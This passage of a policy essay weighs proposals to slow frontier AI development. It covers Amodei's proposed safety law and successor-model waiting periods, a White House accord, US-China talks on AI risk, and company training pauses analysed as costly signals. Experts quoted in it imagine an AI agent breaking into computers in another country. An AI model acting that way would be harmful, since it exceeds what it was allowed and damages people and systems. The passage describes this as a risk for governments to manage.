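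Amodei's proposed law would do more, requiring risk assessments, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The AI Futures Project's version of this rule would make them wait nine months.

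Suppose a company builds a new model every four months, each with the help of the last. A law requiring a 90-day wait could lengthen that cycle to seven months at most, because researchers could still use older models in the meantime. The law would apply to every American developer, so the careful ones would not lose ground to the others, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's essay does not settle this. Rivalry with authoritarian states is only one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and these reasons would still apply if China agreed to stop.

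### Washington and Beijing

According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's first essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP described it as a voluntary agreement under which companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord extended a mild version of Anthropic's first step to companies that had not volunteered for it, but did not require any of them to slow AI development.

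Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more, and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar wrote "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" when he promoted the bill on the evening Amodei's second essay appeared.

The United States and China reached a small agreement during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the difference is less significant than it looks. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the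 American wording.

Neither government promised to restrain its developers. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to handle emergencies such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He pointed out that China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

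The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place or produced anything. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips just before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month.

The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, in a passage that Alberto quotes. The paper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and stronger measures against copying American models. This is evidence that China will reject an American proposal for a joint slowdown that also keeps China behind. It doesn't show how Chinese leaders would respond to an American halt, because the United States had not halted anything.

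### Cheap steps, costly steps and one legal system

The table compares the main acts of restraint by what prompted them and how others responded.

| Act | Prompted by | What it cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Its own security failures | Weeks of training | No clear case of a rival following |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training, August | Its own review after security failures | Weeks of some training | No clear case of a rival following |
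| Anthropic's evaluator pledge, September | A wish to set an example | Some secrecy, little speed | OpenAI promised the same, then gave narrower access |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | A wish for higher safety standards | At least six weeks | Too early to judge |

Rivals clearly followed only the step that required the least sacrifice. In Kydd's model, such steps reveal the least about trustworthiness. OpenAI's narrower access may mean that its promise was insincere, but it could also mean that OpenAI supported the idea and found it awkward to let outsiders see valuable secrets. There are too few cases to conclude that steps requiring greater sacrifice fail. The companies that paused in the summer did not invite rivals to do the same, and rivals have had little time to respond to the November delay.

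Companies may be easier to coordinate than countries. One president could bring together the heads of six American companies to sign the same accord, and a state attorney general could sue one that behaved recklessly. METR has staff working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has a better chance of learning whether the other is keeping its promises. The United States and China, by contrast, have no common authority and no inspectors both have agreed to admit.

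Countries have an advantage over companies in other ways. Antitrust law does not stop two governments from agreeing to halt AI development, and each could stop all its own companies at once. But a country would lose far more if the attempt failed. Altman risked some trade secrets and perhaps some market share by following Amodei. A Chinese leader who followed an American halt would risk China's security on the belief that American companies had stopped.
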